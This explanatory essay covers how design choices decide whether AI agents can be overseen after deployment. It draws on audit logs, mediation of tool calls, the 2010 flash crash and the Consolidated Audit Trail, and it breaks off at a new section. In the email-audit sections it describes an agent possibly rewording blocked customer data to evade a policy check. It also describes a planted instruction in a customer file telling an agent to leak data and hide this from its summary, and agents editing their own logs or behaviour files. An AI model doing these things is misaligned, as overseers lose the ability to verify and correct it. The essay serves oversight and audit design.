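# Design choices that decide whether AI agents can be overseen after deployment

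## What oversight after deployment requires

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. An agent can book a flight, for example, while a chatbot answers questions about flights. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. Oversight after deployment is anything people do to investigate or restrain an agent once it is in use.

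Testing an agent before release does not remove the need for oversight after deployment. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that such tests miss what users and deployers add later, such as further training or a connection to an outside service. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for the EU's AI Act. The Act mostly regulates models and systems as separate technical products, while an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions; access to a payment system, for example, creates the risk of paying the wrong person.

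### One refund, step by step

Suppose a support clerk at an online shop asks an AI agent to refund the customer on order 4417, whose kettle arrived broken. The clerk is the user, who tells the agent what to do, and the shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work.

The instruction goes first to the harness, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The harness adds the shop's standing rules (say, that refunds under £100 need no approval) and a list of available tools, then sends everything to the model as text. The model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. It takes in text and produces text, and cannot directly access the shop's accounts. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a program, query a database, send a message or take some other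 action.

The model's first tool call is to look up order 4417. The harness runs the query, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model then makes a second tool call, to refund £40 to the card used for the payment. The harness forwards this call to the payment company along with a secret key that identifies the shop. The payment company moves the money and returns a confirmation number. A third call emails the customer, then the model writes a closing line for the clerk and the loop stops.

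Real deployments often have more layers. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* describes tools that fetch data, tools that act, and whole agents that serve as tools for other agents, such as a "Refund agent". In that arrangement, the clerk instructs a support agent, which hands the job to a refund agent, and the authority to spend the shop's money passes through both agents. The delegation chain is the sequence of people and programs through which authority passes. The parts may also come from different companies, with one developing the model and another the harness.

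Four design choices along this path decide most of what anyone can do about the refund afterwards.

Every message and tool call passes through the harness, so its developer and the shop can choose what to record. They might keep everything, or only a line reading "refund issued, 14:02". Either would be a log, which is any stored record, even if it is incomplete or has been altered. A log is an audit record only if an outsider can use it to establish what the agent did, under whose authority, and whether anyone has altered the record since.

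The key that the payment company receives identifies the shop, but it doesn't show whether a clerk or an agent made the request, which agent it was, or whom the agent was acting for. An agent identifier supplies some or all of that information. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the link between an agent and a legally responsible person to a car's licence plate and the registry behind it. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it only when, for example, a legal claim requires it.

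The shop also needs mediation, which means sending every tool call through a component outside the model that can record, allow, change or refuse the call before it takes effect. The standing rule about £100 is not mediation, because it is only text that the model may fail to follow. A component that holds every refund above £100 until a manager approves it works whatever the model puts out. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, observes that an agent barred from an action might get a human to take it instead, by sending an email that the rules allow. A shop that checks only the payment tool, rather than every tool call, would miss a message asking the accounts department for a £400 bank transfer.

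Finally, someone decides where the weights run. If they are hosted, a company keeps them on its own servers and the harness reaches them over a network. That company receives the text of each request and can refuse the next one. If they are local, the shop has downloaded them onto machines it controls, so the model's developer receives no requests and cannot cut off access.

### Finding out and stepping in

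Oversight combines two powers that are easy to run together. Audit is finding out what happened, and constraint is changing what happens next.

Suppose the refund agent malfunctions overnight and starts refunding customers who never complained. If the harness keeps a full audit record but sends its tool calls straight to the payment company, the shop will know in the morning exactly which 900 refunds went out, but it will have had no chance to stop them. If the harness instead keeps no record, but the payment company blocks the shop's key after the fiftieth refund, the losses stop there. But nobody can easily separate the genuine refunds from the mistakes, or tell whether the cause was a fault in the model, a badly written rule or a fraudulent message from outside.

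The power to constrain an agent can prevent harm, but it can also block legitimate actions. De Filippi and Hassan (2016), in *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*, note that law generally acts after a breach, through police and courts, whereas software can stop most people from committing the breach at all. Their example of the drawback is copy protection on music and films, which also blocks lawful copying because the exceptions in copyright law are hard to write into code. A fixed £100 ceiling on refunds has the same defect, since it also blocks a full refund for a £140 coat that arrived torn.

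Having a person approve actions at the checkpoint helps, but Shavit and colleagues warn that someone who must approve many actions has little time to consider each and may approve them without scrutiny. As a lighter alternative, they suggest a ledger of the agent's actions that the user reads afterwards. This covers more actions without slowing the agent much, but they say that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. So a refund that the shop can cancel within a day can be left to the ledger, while an irrevocable transfer abroad should require approval.

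Speed alone weakens auditing. Chan and colleagues note that an agent may take many consequential actions before any human notices. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring will work on agents whose decisions are hard to interpret and whose speed and scale are unprecedented. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) draw a design rule from the same problem: the less available humans are to correct errors, the less the system should be able to do.

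Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent halted while arranging a meeting for five people, with two invitations already sent. Similarly, if someone stops the refund agent after it has sent the money but before it has marked the order as refunded, the next agent to open the order may pay a second time. Whoever cleans up needs to know how far the first agent got. Constraint therefore depends on audit more than the two definitions suggest, though a company can still build either without the other.

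### Who does the overseeing

Several parties have a stake in the refund, but the same design gives them very different powers. The table covers a system with hosted weights and no special provision for outsiders.

| Overseer | What they can find out | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk (user) | The conversation, and the agent's actions if the harness displays them | Can stop the task, if the harness offers a way to |
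| Shop (deployer) | Everything the harness stored | The rules, the tools, the spending limits and the key |
| Model's developer, hosting the weights | Text going into and out of the model, for as long as the company keeps it | Can refuse requests or close the account |
| Payment company (outside service) | The refund request, without the conversation behind it | Can reject the request or block the key |
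| Customer (affected third party) | An email and a line on a bank statement | Can complain or sue |
| Court or regulator | Whatever someone kept and the law can make them hand over | Can order the others to act, if it can identify and reach them |

A feature that helps one of these parties may prevent oversight by another. A shop that deletes its conversations every night protects its customers' privacy, but a court can't review those conversations later. A log that the shop's staff can edit is good enough for finding software faults, but a customer in a dispute with the shop has little reason to trust it.

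Shavit and colleagues give an example of divided responsibility. A user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate them, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Because each can blame the others, the white paper proposes that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. That requires someone outside the dispute to be able to reconstruct what happened. The airline must also be able to tell an agent from a traveller to know when to ask for a human's consent.

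The same white paper recommends that more than one party be able to switch an agent off, and names the deployer and the operator of the agent's hardware in addition to the user. This is sensible for hosted systems, but when the shop runs local weights on its own machines, it is both deployer and hardware operator, so the redundancy between those two roles is lost.

### Regulability

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described this dependence on design in writing about the internet. *Code v2* (Lessig, 2006) calls behaviour "regulable" if it can be regulated, notes that it is more regulable in some places or times than in others, and concludes that regulability is "a function of design." The book's main illustration is a pair of university networks from the mid-1990s. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a wall socket and use the internet anonymously, a policy chosen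 by the provost, a scholar of free speech. Harvard Law School required people to register each machine first, and could trace activity on the network back to it. Both networks led to the same internet, but only Harvard could find out who had done what.

Chicago's version was close to the norm. The internet's basic protocols move packets of data between numerical addresses, and they can do this without information about who the sender is, where the sender is or what the packet contains. Lessig imagines a Pennsylvania law that forbids children to view pornography. To enforce it, the state must know whether a user is a child, whether that child is in Pennsylvania and what is on the screen. The early internet supplied none of this information. The payment company in the refund example is in much the same position when it receives only a valid key. An agent system's regulability is how far its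 design lets an outside authority observe and constrain what people do with it.

More identification is not always better. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, a short essay for *Harvard Magazine*, Lessig observes that the features that hamper prosecutors also let information out of Bosnia and East Timor. Identification can also be narrow or broad. A certificate might prove only that its holder is an adult, or it might reveal the holder's name, address and age. Chan and colleagues propose a similarly narrow option for agents, in which the other party learns only that a real person is responsible.

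Research on AI agents came to these questions through concerns about safety and accountability. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices, which included making agents attributable and interruptible. The following year, Chan and colleagues examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, including how each would work where no single company runs the agents. They did not recommend adopting these measures immediately, because the measures threaten privacy and could concentrate power. Their 2025 follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, covers systems outside the agent. It compares most AI safety research to driver training, and these outside systems to traffic lights and speed cameras. However well a developer trains a model, the training does not assure the payment company that a person will answer for an illegal refund.

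Researchers, company staff and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 included auditability among ten principles in international guidance on managing the risks of agents. Their definition requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards.

### What a later decision can still change

Safin and Balta argue that designers should plan for auditability and reversibility from the start rather than retrofit them. This matters less for features that are easy to add later. Harvard, for example, added registration on top of the internet's protocols without changing them. This was possible because the internet's designers had kept the core simple and left jobs such as authentication to the applications at its edges. A shop can likewise add a checking component to the next version of its harness. An identifier is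 harder to add because the payment company must also recognise it.

Governments can force a retrofit when they know who would have to carry it out. Wiretapping became harder as American telephone networks moved to a design in which calls no longer followed a predictable path, and in 1994 Congress required telephone companies to build networks that preserved the ability to wiretap. Lessig thinks this kind of rule works well on telephone companies because there are few of them and compliance is fairly easy to verify. The government also initially agreed to pay part of the cost.

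Music sharing shows how hard enforcement becomes without such a company. Copyright law forced Napster, which ran a central service, to close within a few years of its launch in 1999. Its successors used protocols such as BitTorrent that had no central point, and De Filippi and Hassan wrote in 2016 that every legal attempt to shut BitTorrent down had failed. Downloadable weights raise the same difficulty. A developer that hosts its model can tighten the rules at any time, and can still decide to release the weights later. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall the copies, and a new safeguard applies only to copies whose users choose to install it.

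A failure to keep records is also irreversible. The shop can turn on full logging this afternoon, but that will not create a record of last month's refunds. Even the records that exist may take months to piece together if they are scattered across many firms with different formats and clocks.

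## The 2010 flash crash and the audit trail built after it

American regulators had to work from scattered records after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell by more than five per cent within minutes and soon recovered. Two agencies investigated. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees trading in shares and share options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts that fix the price of a later purchase or sale. Much of the trading that day came from computer programs following rules people had set in advance. These programs were far simpler than AI agents, but they too acted faster than anyone could follow.

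### The crash

Prices were drifting down that day on news of the European debt crisis. At about 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The firm had 75,000 contracts to sell, worth more than $4 billion, as the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton noted in *Crash Cart* (2010). The program aimed to sell an amount equal to nine per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

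This rule was flawed because volume can rise without anyone new wanting to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade many times a second, bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports the agencies' finding that in the worst 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program counted these trades as volume and sold faster. Orders to buy the futures fell from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

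The fall spread to shares through traders who worked in both markets. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), about 86 per cent of securities stayed within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, but a few of the rest traded at one cent. Some firms had to quote prices for both buying and selling, and they could meet this duty with a "stub quote", a price so extreme that they never expected anyone to accept it. Once the serious buyers had withdrawn, automatic sell orders could trade at these prices.

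At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the S&P contract for five seconds, and the price then rebounded. The pause could work without anyone knowing why the price had fallen. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares, but the effect was less certain because other exchanges kept trading normally. Some people thought orders had moved to those exchanges and pushed prices down further, while others thought the slowdown had drawn in buyers.

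### Reconstructing the day

The agencies published their preliminary findings twelve days after the crash. The final report came out on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. For the share market, the SEC gathered data on more than 19 billion shares traded on the day of the crash, and the best quotes at every millisecond on each exchange for over 7,800 securities, according to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010). Trades took microseconds, but the preliminary findings describe the collection of trading data as "neither standardized nor fully automated."

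The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains what was wrong with the older records. When the SEC asked brokers for records known as "blue sheets", it received completed trades but not orders that had been changed, cancelled or sent on to another firm. A separate system did record orders, but it started with shares listed on Nasdaq and did not cover all exchange-listed shares until 2011. The New York exchanges had their own audit rules, and the options exchanges had another system. Combining these sources meant translating them into one format and then matching the entries, which sometimes failed because two systems had no sufficiently detailed field in common.

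Futures trading was easier to search because the S&P contract traded on a single exchange with its own order records. On 11 May, five days after the crash, the CFTC's chairman told Congress about an account that had only sold while prices were falling.

Identifying a large seller did not settle the cause. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with manipulating the same futures market, and alleged that Sarao's orders had contributed to the crash. They accused Sarao of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to give other traders a false impression of demand. Some economists have since argued that these orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash. To test such a claim, investigators need records of cancelled orders as well as completed trades, and blue sheets omit cancelled orders.

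### How the audit trail follows an order

The SEC proposed a remedy on 26 May 2010 and adopted it in 2012 as Rule 613. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database covering orders in shares and options across all American markets.

Suppose a customer asks broker A to buy 500 shares, and broker A passes the order to broker B, which sends it to an exchange.

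1. Broker A reports that it has received a new order, with its own reference number and a code for the customer.
2. When A passes the order on, A reports sending it and B reports receiving it. B gives the order a reference number of its own.
3. B and the exchange do the same for the next transfer.
4. The exchange reports the trade. If the customer changes or cancels the order first, the firms report that instead.
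5. The database joins the reference numbers end to end, which the plan calls a "daisy chain", and gives the whole sequence a single identifier.

The sender and the receiver both report each transfer, so if one firm omits or alters an entry, the two firms' records usually won't match. This brings the database close to an audit record in the strict sense. The database is also expensive, and some trading firms want to drop reports they regard as duplicates.

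Under a 2020 arrangement, a broker puts the customer's taxpayer number through a scrambling function and submits only the result, which the system scrambles again to produce the final customer code. The same person therefore has the same code at every broker, so an investigator can follow that person's trading without knowing their name, but must ask a broker to learn it. The trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues propose for agents would work in much the same way.

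The audit trail covers shares and options but not futures, so the $4 billion futures sale that regulators blamed for the crash would not appear in it. An investigator would still have to combine the trail with the futures exchange's records.

### Cost, privacy and control

The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and brokers began reporting in phases in 2020. In July 2024, twelve years after the rule and fourteen after the crash, the exchanges told the SEC that the system was fully in place.

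In 2016 the SEC estimated that the audit trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million, partly because the plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year and 154 trillion events arrived in 2024. Savings have since brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. Some of them make the audit trail slower or less convenient to use, because they relax the deadlines for linking orders and the rules for storing data and reprocessing late reports.

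The exchanges and the brokers have disputed who should pay for the audit trail. The SEC's 2023 funding order split the cost between them but let the exchanges pass their share on to the brokers, who could therefore have been liable for the entire amount (ThinkAdvisor, *Citadel Securities Wins Case on SEC Audit Trail Funding*, 2025). Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade body, challenged the order, and in July 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2025) struck it down as arbitrary and capricious. After the ruling, the exchanges kept the database running on reserves they had already collected.

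In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement that divides the cost equally among the exchanges, the buyers' brokers and the sellers' brokers, and bars the exchanges from recovering their third through a separate fee on their members. Brokers will be billed under it until March 2028. Citadel and the association went back to court the month it was approved. The brokers' resentment is understandable, since they have no vote on the committee that runs the system. By FINRA's count, four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the committee's 27 votes.

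Privacy has been just as contentious. The original plan called for customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC allowed the exchanges to stop collecting the most sensitive of these in 2020 and most of the rest in 2025. In January 2026 it made the change permanent and let them delete what they had stored. The customer code remains, and the American Securities Association objects to that too. Its president calls the code "Orwellian" in the association's *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order*. The association renewed its objections in July 2026 after a leak of SEC case files, as Randall reported in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026).

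On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to scrap Rule 613 and run the trail itself with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would send it much the same data as before. The change is intended to save more than $100 million a year (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). The proposal would let most firms' clocks drift by up to 50 milliseconds, and clocks used only for manual orders by up to one second (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Two firms' clocks could then be a tenth of a second apart, long enough for trading programs to act many times, so timestamps alone will not always show which firm acted first. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

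### Checking orders before they reach the exchange

The audit trail records trades but cannot stop them, whereas the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block certain orders before they reach an exchange. Brokers often let customers' computers send orders through the broker's own connection, and before the rule some brokers did not check these orders at all. Brokers must now run automatic checks that block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself so that customers cannot switch them off.

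This is mediation, like the component that holds refunds above £100 in the earlier example. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the crash, and most of it took effect in July 2011, thirteen years before the audit trail was complete. Each broker could install its own checks without first agreeing on a format with every other firm.

In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the exchanges, and the firm's checks did not stop them. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later fined it $12 million for breaking the market access rule.

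Even good checks at every broker might not have prevented the flash crash. A broker sees only its own customers' orders, and many of the trades in the crash would have looked acceptable individually. This problem calls for a market-wide safeguard, like the five-second pause. After the crash, the exchanges introduced similar pauses for individual shares.

### From trading programs to AI agents

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain argues that the flash crash is a warning about AI agents. In the podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), which discusses his *Atlantic* essay "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", he starts with programs that people set up and then stop watching. Such a program suits the conditions its owner expected, but other people's programs change those conditions.

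Zittrain's simplest example is a used book on Amazon that reached a price of about $2.4 million. One seller's program apparently kept its price one per cent below the competing copy. The other seller probably didn't own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if an order came in, so its program set a price about 30 per cent above the first seller's. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raised both prices by nearly 29 per cent a round, which takes a $20 book past $2 million in under fifty rounds.

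Zittrain thinks AI agents make this worse because they choose how to pursue the goals their users give them and can act on outside services. They may also keep acting after their users stop paying attention. An early precedent is the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself across the internet far beyond what its author intended. When agents act in the gaps between organisations, Zittrain says, "nobody is asked to internalize the risk". Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* extends the comparison to a cascade outside finance among agents that are each doing their job correctly.

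The flash crash supports the first part of this argument well. The selling program did what its owner had asked, and the damage came from its interaction with other programs. The episode gives less reason for optimism about what regulators could do about agents. The Consolidated Audit Trail took twelve years to go from rule to full operation, even under favorable conditions. The exchanges were few and licensed, the law already required them and the brokers to keep records, and the SEC could order them to cooperate. They also had a common vocabulary, since an order means much the same thing at every firm.

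Agents have few of these advantages. One agent might send an email, edit a file and book a hotel in the same minute, through three companies with no common regulator and no shared definition of an event. To trace the refund from the earlier example this way, the shop's support agent, its refund agent and the payment company would each have to report every handover to one database. Engineers have proposed internet standards for agents' audit records, and the EU's AI Act includes logging duties, but neither creates such a database.

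The market access rule looks easier to copy, at least where an agent must go through a regulated business to do harm. Payment companies are already licensed, and a regulator could require them to enforce a spending limit on each agent's key. The limit would still hold if the user forgot about the agent, the situation that worries Zittrain. Asking the user to confirm each action is a weaker protection, as Zittrain admits, because people approve such requests without reading them.

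A spending limit would not help with an agent that only sends messages, or with thousands of agents that each stay within their limits but together cause trouble. In 2010 the futures exchange could halt the S&P contract because all trading in it took place there. There is no single place where someone could pause all the agents that work across email, shops and banks.

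## A misdirected email and the record needed to explain it

Developers of AI agents lack the shared vocabulary that helped American brokers and exchanges build their audit trail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical example to set out what an audit trail for agents would have to contain. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient points out that the email disclosed too much. The company then has to establish what happened, whether the agent complied with its policy, and who or what was responsible.

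The company probably has a log, since developers use tracing tools to debug their agents, but a log made for debugging may not contain the answers to these questions. Nian and colleagues describe a dashboard that shows prompts and tool names but leaves out approvals, the kind of data involved and the identity of the caller. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) also distinguishes logging from evidence, which a system has to produce deliberately for an auditor or regulator.

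### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues break a complete verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part requires the record to meet a condition.

Reviewers must be able to recover an agent's actions from the record. From an entry reading "database queried, 14:01", they can tell that the agent looked something up, but not whose records came back. The paper therefore measures coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, separately from fidelity, the share of necessary details recorded for those actions. If the log has an entry for every action in the email run, but each entry keeps only the tool's name and the time and omits what the agent asked for and what it received, coverage is 100 per cent. Fidelity is 50 per cent because two of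 the four necessary details are missing, and nobody can tell from the log what the agent disclosed.

The record must also cover the whole run, including retries, refusals, approvals and handovers between agents. Current tools rarely mark these as distinct stages. Gaps are hard to notice because the record looks the same whether an approval never happened or nobody recorded it. Marking the start and end of each stage might help, but the paper treats this as an open problem.

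The company's policy must be checkable, meaning that an auditor can apply its rules to the record mechanically. This can work for a rule such as "no email containing customer data may leave without a manager's prior approval", but not for "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer", which requires someone to judge what a reader might infer. The paper's formal treatment leaves out rules of the second kind, which is a limitation here because a dispute about an email is quite likely to depend on its wording.

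Even a mechanical rule may need facts from several steps. A company might allow its agent to read customer records and to email outsiders, but not to email outsiders after reading the records. Tallam points out that existing policy engines, the programs that allow or block requests, check each request separately and so miss such combinations.

An auditor must be able to trace who was responsible for an action. Nian and colleagues imagine that agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses an outside company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. If the log records only B, an auditor can see that B made the request, but not that A began the task or that B chose the add-on while the task was running. Tallam describes a similar fault in authorisation systems, which typically record only the most recent caller in a delegation chain.

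Finally, the evidence must be intact. If an employee can edit the log without leaving a trace, even a full, detailed record may be fabricated. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected their records against undetected changes.

The paper defines a run as auditable when its record meets a minimum score on each condition. Each deployer sets those minimums, and the paper offers no evidence about where to set them, so a company could choose minimums that its existing log already meets.

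### The blocked draft and the approval

Suppose the record of the email run contains only the database query and the sent message. The agent appears to have looked up a customer and sent out too much, with nobody checking. Nian and colleagues then describe what happened in between. The agent first tried to send a different email, which a policy check blocked. It changed the text and tried again, and this time a human approved the message.

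The blocked attempt could count for or against the agent. The agent may have removed the customer's account details, as it was supposed to, and then made an unrelated mistake. Or it may have reworded them so that the check no longer detected them. An entry reading "blocked, then sent" is consistent with both explanations. To tell which happened, an auditor needs the text of both drafts and the reason for the block.

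The manager's approval also changes the verdict, because the email then complied with a rule that requires such approval for customer data, even though it disclosed too much. The fault may lie with the manager, or with a rule that relies on a busy person to catch such mistakes. But this holds only if the manager approved the final version before it went out. It also matters whether the manager saw the full text or just a one-line summary above an approval button. A good record would therefore link the approval to the exact text and keep what the manager's screen displayed.

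The company needs these details to decide whether to repair the agent, rewrite the rule or retrain the manager. They also affect which of the three a court might blame, though they don't change what the recipient received.

### A rule that nobody can check

Under the approval rule, an auditor has to know whether the email contained customer data, whether a manager approved it, and whether the approval came before the agent sent it. If the record shows that the email contained customer data, that a manager approved it at 14:03, and that the agent sent it at 14:04, the agent complied. If the approval field instead reads "none", the agent broke the rule. If the record's format has no approval field, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues treat this as a third outcome, "undecidable".

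They state the general point as a proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let *R* be the set of fields that the record preserves about the steps bearing on that rule. If *R* lacks any member of *F*, the rule is undecidable, meaning that an auditor cannot determine from the record whether it was followed.

The proof follows directly from the definitions, and its authors call it "not a deep result". It matters in practice because it holds however many events are logged. A company could log ten million emails in a format without an approval field, and the log would not show whether a manager had approved any of them.

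The proposition is slightly too strong when read literally. If the record shows that an email contained only the office's opening hours, the email complied whether or not anyone approved it, so an auditor could clear it without the missing field. The missing field is a problem for emails that did contain customer data, which are the ones people complain about.

If six of a company's ten rules depend on approval, none of the six can be checked when the record omits it. Adding an approval field later will not help with an email already sent, unless the approval left a trace somewhere else, such as a message in the manager's inbox. Designers therefore have to consider the rules before they choose a format for the record, but they cannot foresee every rule that a regulator or an angry customer will later want to apply.

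### A hash chain with three entries

A log can have every necessary field and still be open to tampering. A common protection is the hash chain, which relies on a function that turns any text into a short code, here called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and finding two texts with the same fingerprint is impractical. In a hash chain, the system calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint.

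Here is a chain for the email. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones, which are 64 characters long when made with the widely used SHA-256 function.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, first draft blocked, contains account details | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03, manager approves second draft | 7c1e | b290 |
| 3 | 14:04, second draft sent | b290 | 41fa |

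Suppose an employee changes "blocked" to "allowed" in entry 1 to hide the first attempt. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint of the altered text gets d853, which does not match the stored 7c1e. The employee could replace the stored fingerprint with d853, but entry 2 would then fail the check because the system calculated its fingerprint using 7c1e. Repairing entry 2 would change its fingerprint and break entry 3.

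With only three entries, the employee can recalculate the whole chain almost instantly, and the result will be internally consistent. The chain protects the record only if someone outside the employee's reach already holds a copy of the final fingerprint, 41fa, because the rewritten chain will end in a different one. Comparing against that copy would also expose the deletion of entry 3, which the chain alone would not show because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

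Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels. The lowest is a log that anyone with access can edit unnoticed. The second is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. The third is a hash chain, and the highest is a digitally signed record. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but others can check it, so an outsider can verify the record without relying on the system that made it. However, if the company holds the key, it can rewrite its own chain and sign it again. Here too, the safeguard is a copy that someone else received earlier.

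Even a perfect chain cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded. If the agent has a second route to the mail server that bypasses the log, it could send another email that way and the three entries would still verify correctly. The chain also cannot show whether an entry was true when it was written. If faulty software writes "manager approves" when the manager has only opened the message, the fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed those words since. Similarly, a company that starts signing its log after the complaint arrives protects it only against later changes.

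### What checking and recording cost

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three kinds of evidence, all from tools that they or their co-authors built.

To show that the problem is widespread, they scanned six open-source agent projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, with a program that looks for security flaws in software without running it. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The authors argue that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

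That is plausible, but the scan did not measure records, and a project with hundreds of these flaws could still keep an excellent log. The raw count may also include many false alarms. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automatic sorting marked 615 of them as probable false alarms. Most of those reflected the wide powers that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions, so the proportion may not be the same for the six projects.

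The evidence on delay is more direct. Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs, also keeps a signed, hash-chained record of the call and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. For an agent that makes 200 calls, the median delay adds up to about 1.7 seconds, and even 23.1 milliseconds a call would add only 4.6 seconds. By the paper's estimate, the model's own processing takes between 1 and 30 seconds a call, so the same run would take between about three minutes and an hour and 40 minutes without Aegis. The median delay would lengthen it by less than one per cent.

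Applying the rules probably accounts for little of that delay. Tallam measured the policy decision alone at single-digit microseconds, though in a partial implementation of a different design. The Aegis figure also includes the time taken to extract the contents of the call, scan them for signs of danger, send the request to the checking program and receive a reply.

False alarms are likely to take more time than the checking itself. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks its developers selected, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a harmless run of 200 calls would produce two or three false alarms. If each waited five minutes for human review, the run would lose about 12 minutes, compared with the 1.7 seconds of computing. The delay figures also exclude storage, and the volume of records helped make the Consolidated Audit Trail so expensive.

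Aegis did not meet all five conditions. It recorded which component made a call, but only part of the delegation chain that led to it. In the email case, it could show that the mail tool sent the message with a manager's approval, but it might not show which earlier agent had chosen the customer data.

The remaining experiments tested what an auditor can recover when the log is missing. As each agent writes, the method slightly shifts the agent's word choices to embed a hidden statistical pattern. An auditor who holds the matching keys can use these patterns to work out which agent wrote which part of a document. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the tokens (words or fragments of words) to the right agent. In a separate test, where the researchers removed every label identifying an agent, the method scored only 21 to 24 per cent on attributing text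 to agents, though the comparison methods scored no more than about 4 per cent.

This technique might identify which agent wrote the sentence that exposed the customer. It could not show whether a manager approved the email, and the authors say it cannot check policies or repair altered records. It also works only if a developer builds in the patterns before the agent writes anything.

The three studies make a good case that detailed recording is practical, at least in the computing time it takes, but they do not yet show that it works as a whole. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not carried out a complete audit of any deployed system and that they examined only open-source projects. A company's private system might keep better or worse records than these projects do.

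### Asking the agent what it did

Asking the agent why it sent the email would be simpler, but its answer is weak evidence because the model writes it from the text that the harness supplies. The model may produce a plausible story about yesterday's run even if that text no longer includes it. If the run is included, an investigator can read the same record directly, and the agent's summary adds no independent support. The answer might still be clear and correct, and could help the investigator decide where to look first.

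Whatever caused the error can also distort the explanation. For example, a customer's file might contain a hidden malicious instruction to include extra data and leave this out of any later summary. Such instructions can also alter the agent's stored memory. In their scan of OpenClaw, Nian and colleagues found an add-on that instructed the agent to change a file that shapes its behaviour in later sessions. An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit its own log if the log is one of those files.

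Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, build their proposal around this weakness. They accept that an agent's records of itself can be useful for monitoring, but argue that these records alone cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. Their design therefore treats the agent as untrusted and has the services it uses keep their own records of each request as they received it. In the email case, the mail provider's copy would show what was in the message, even if the agent's account left something out.

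### Linking records across organisations

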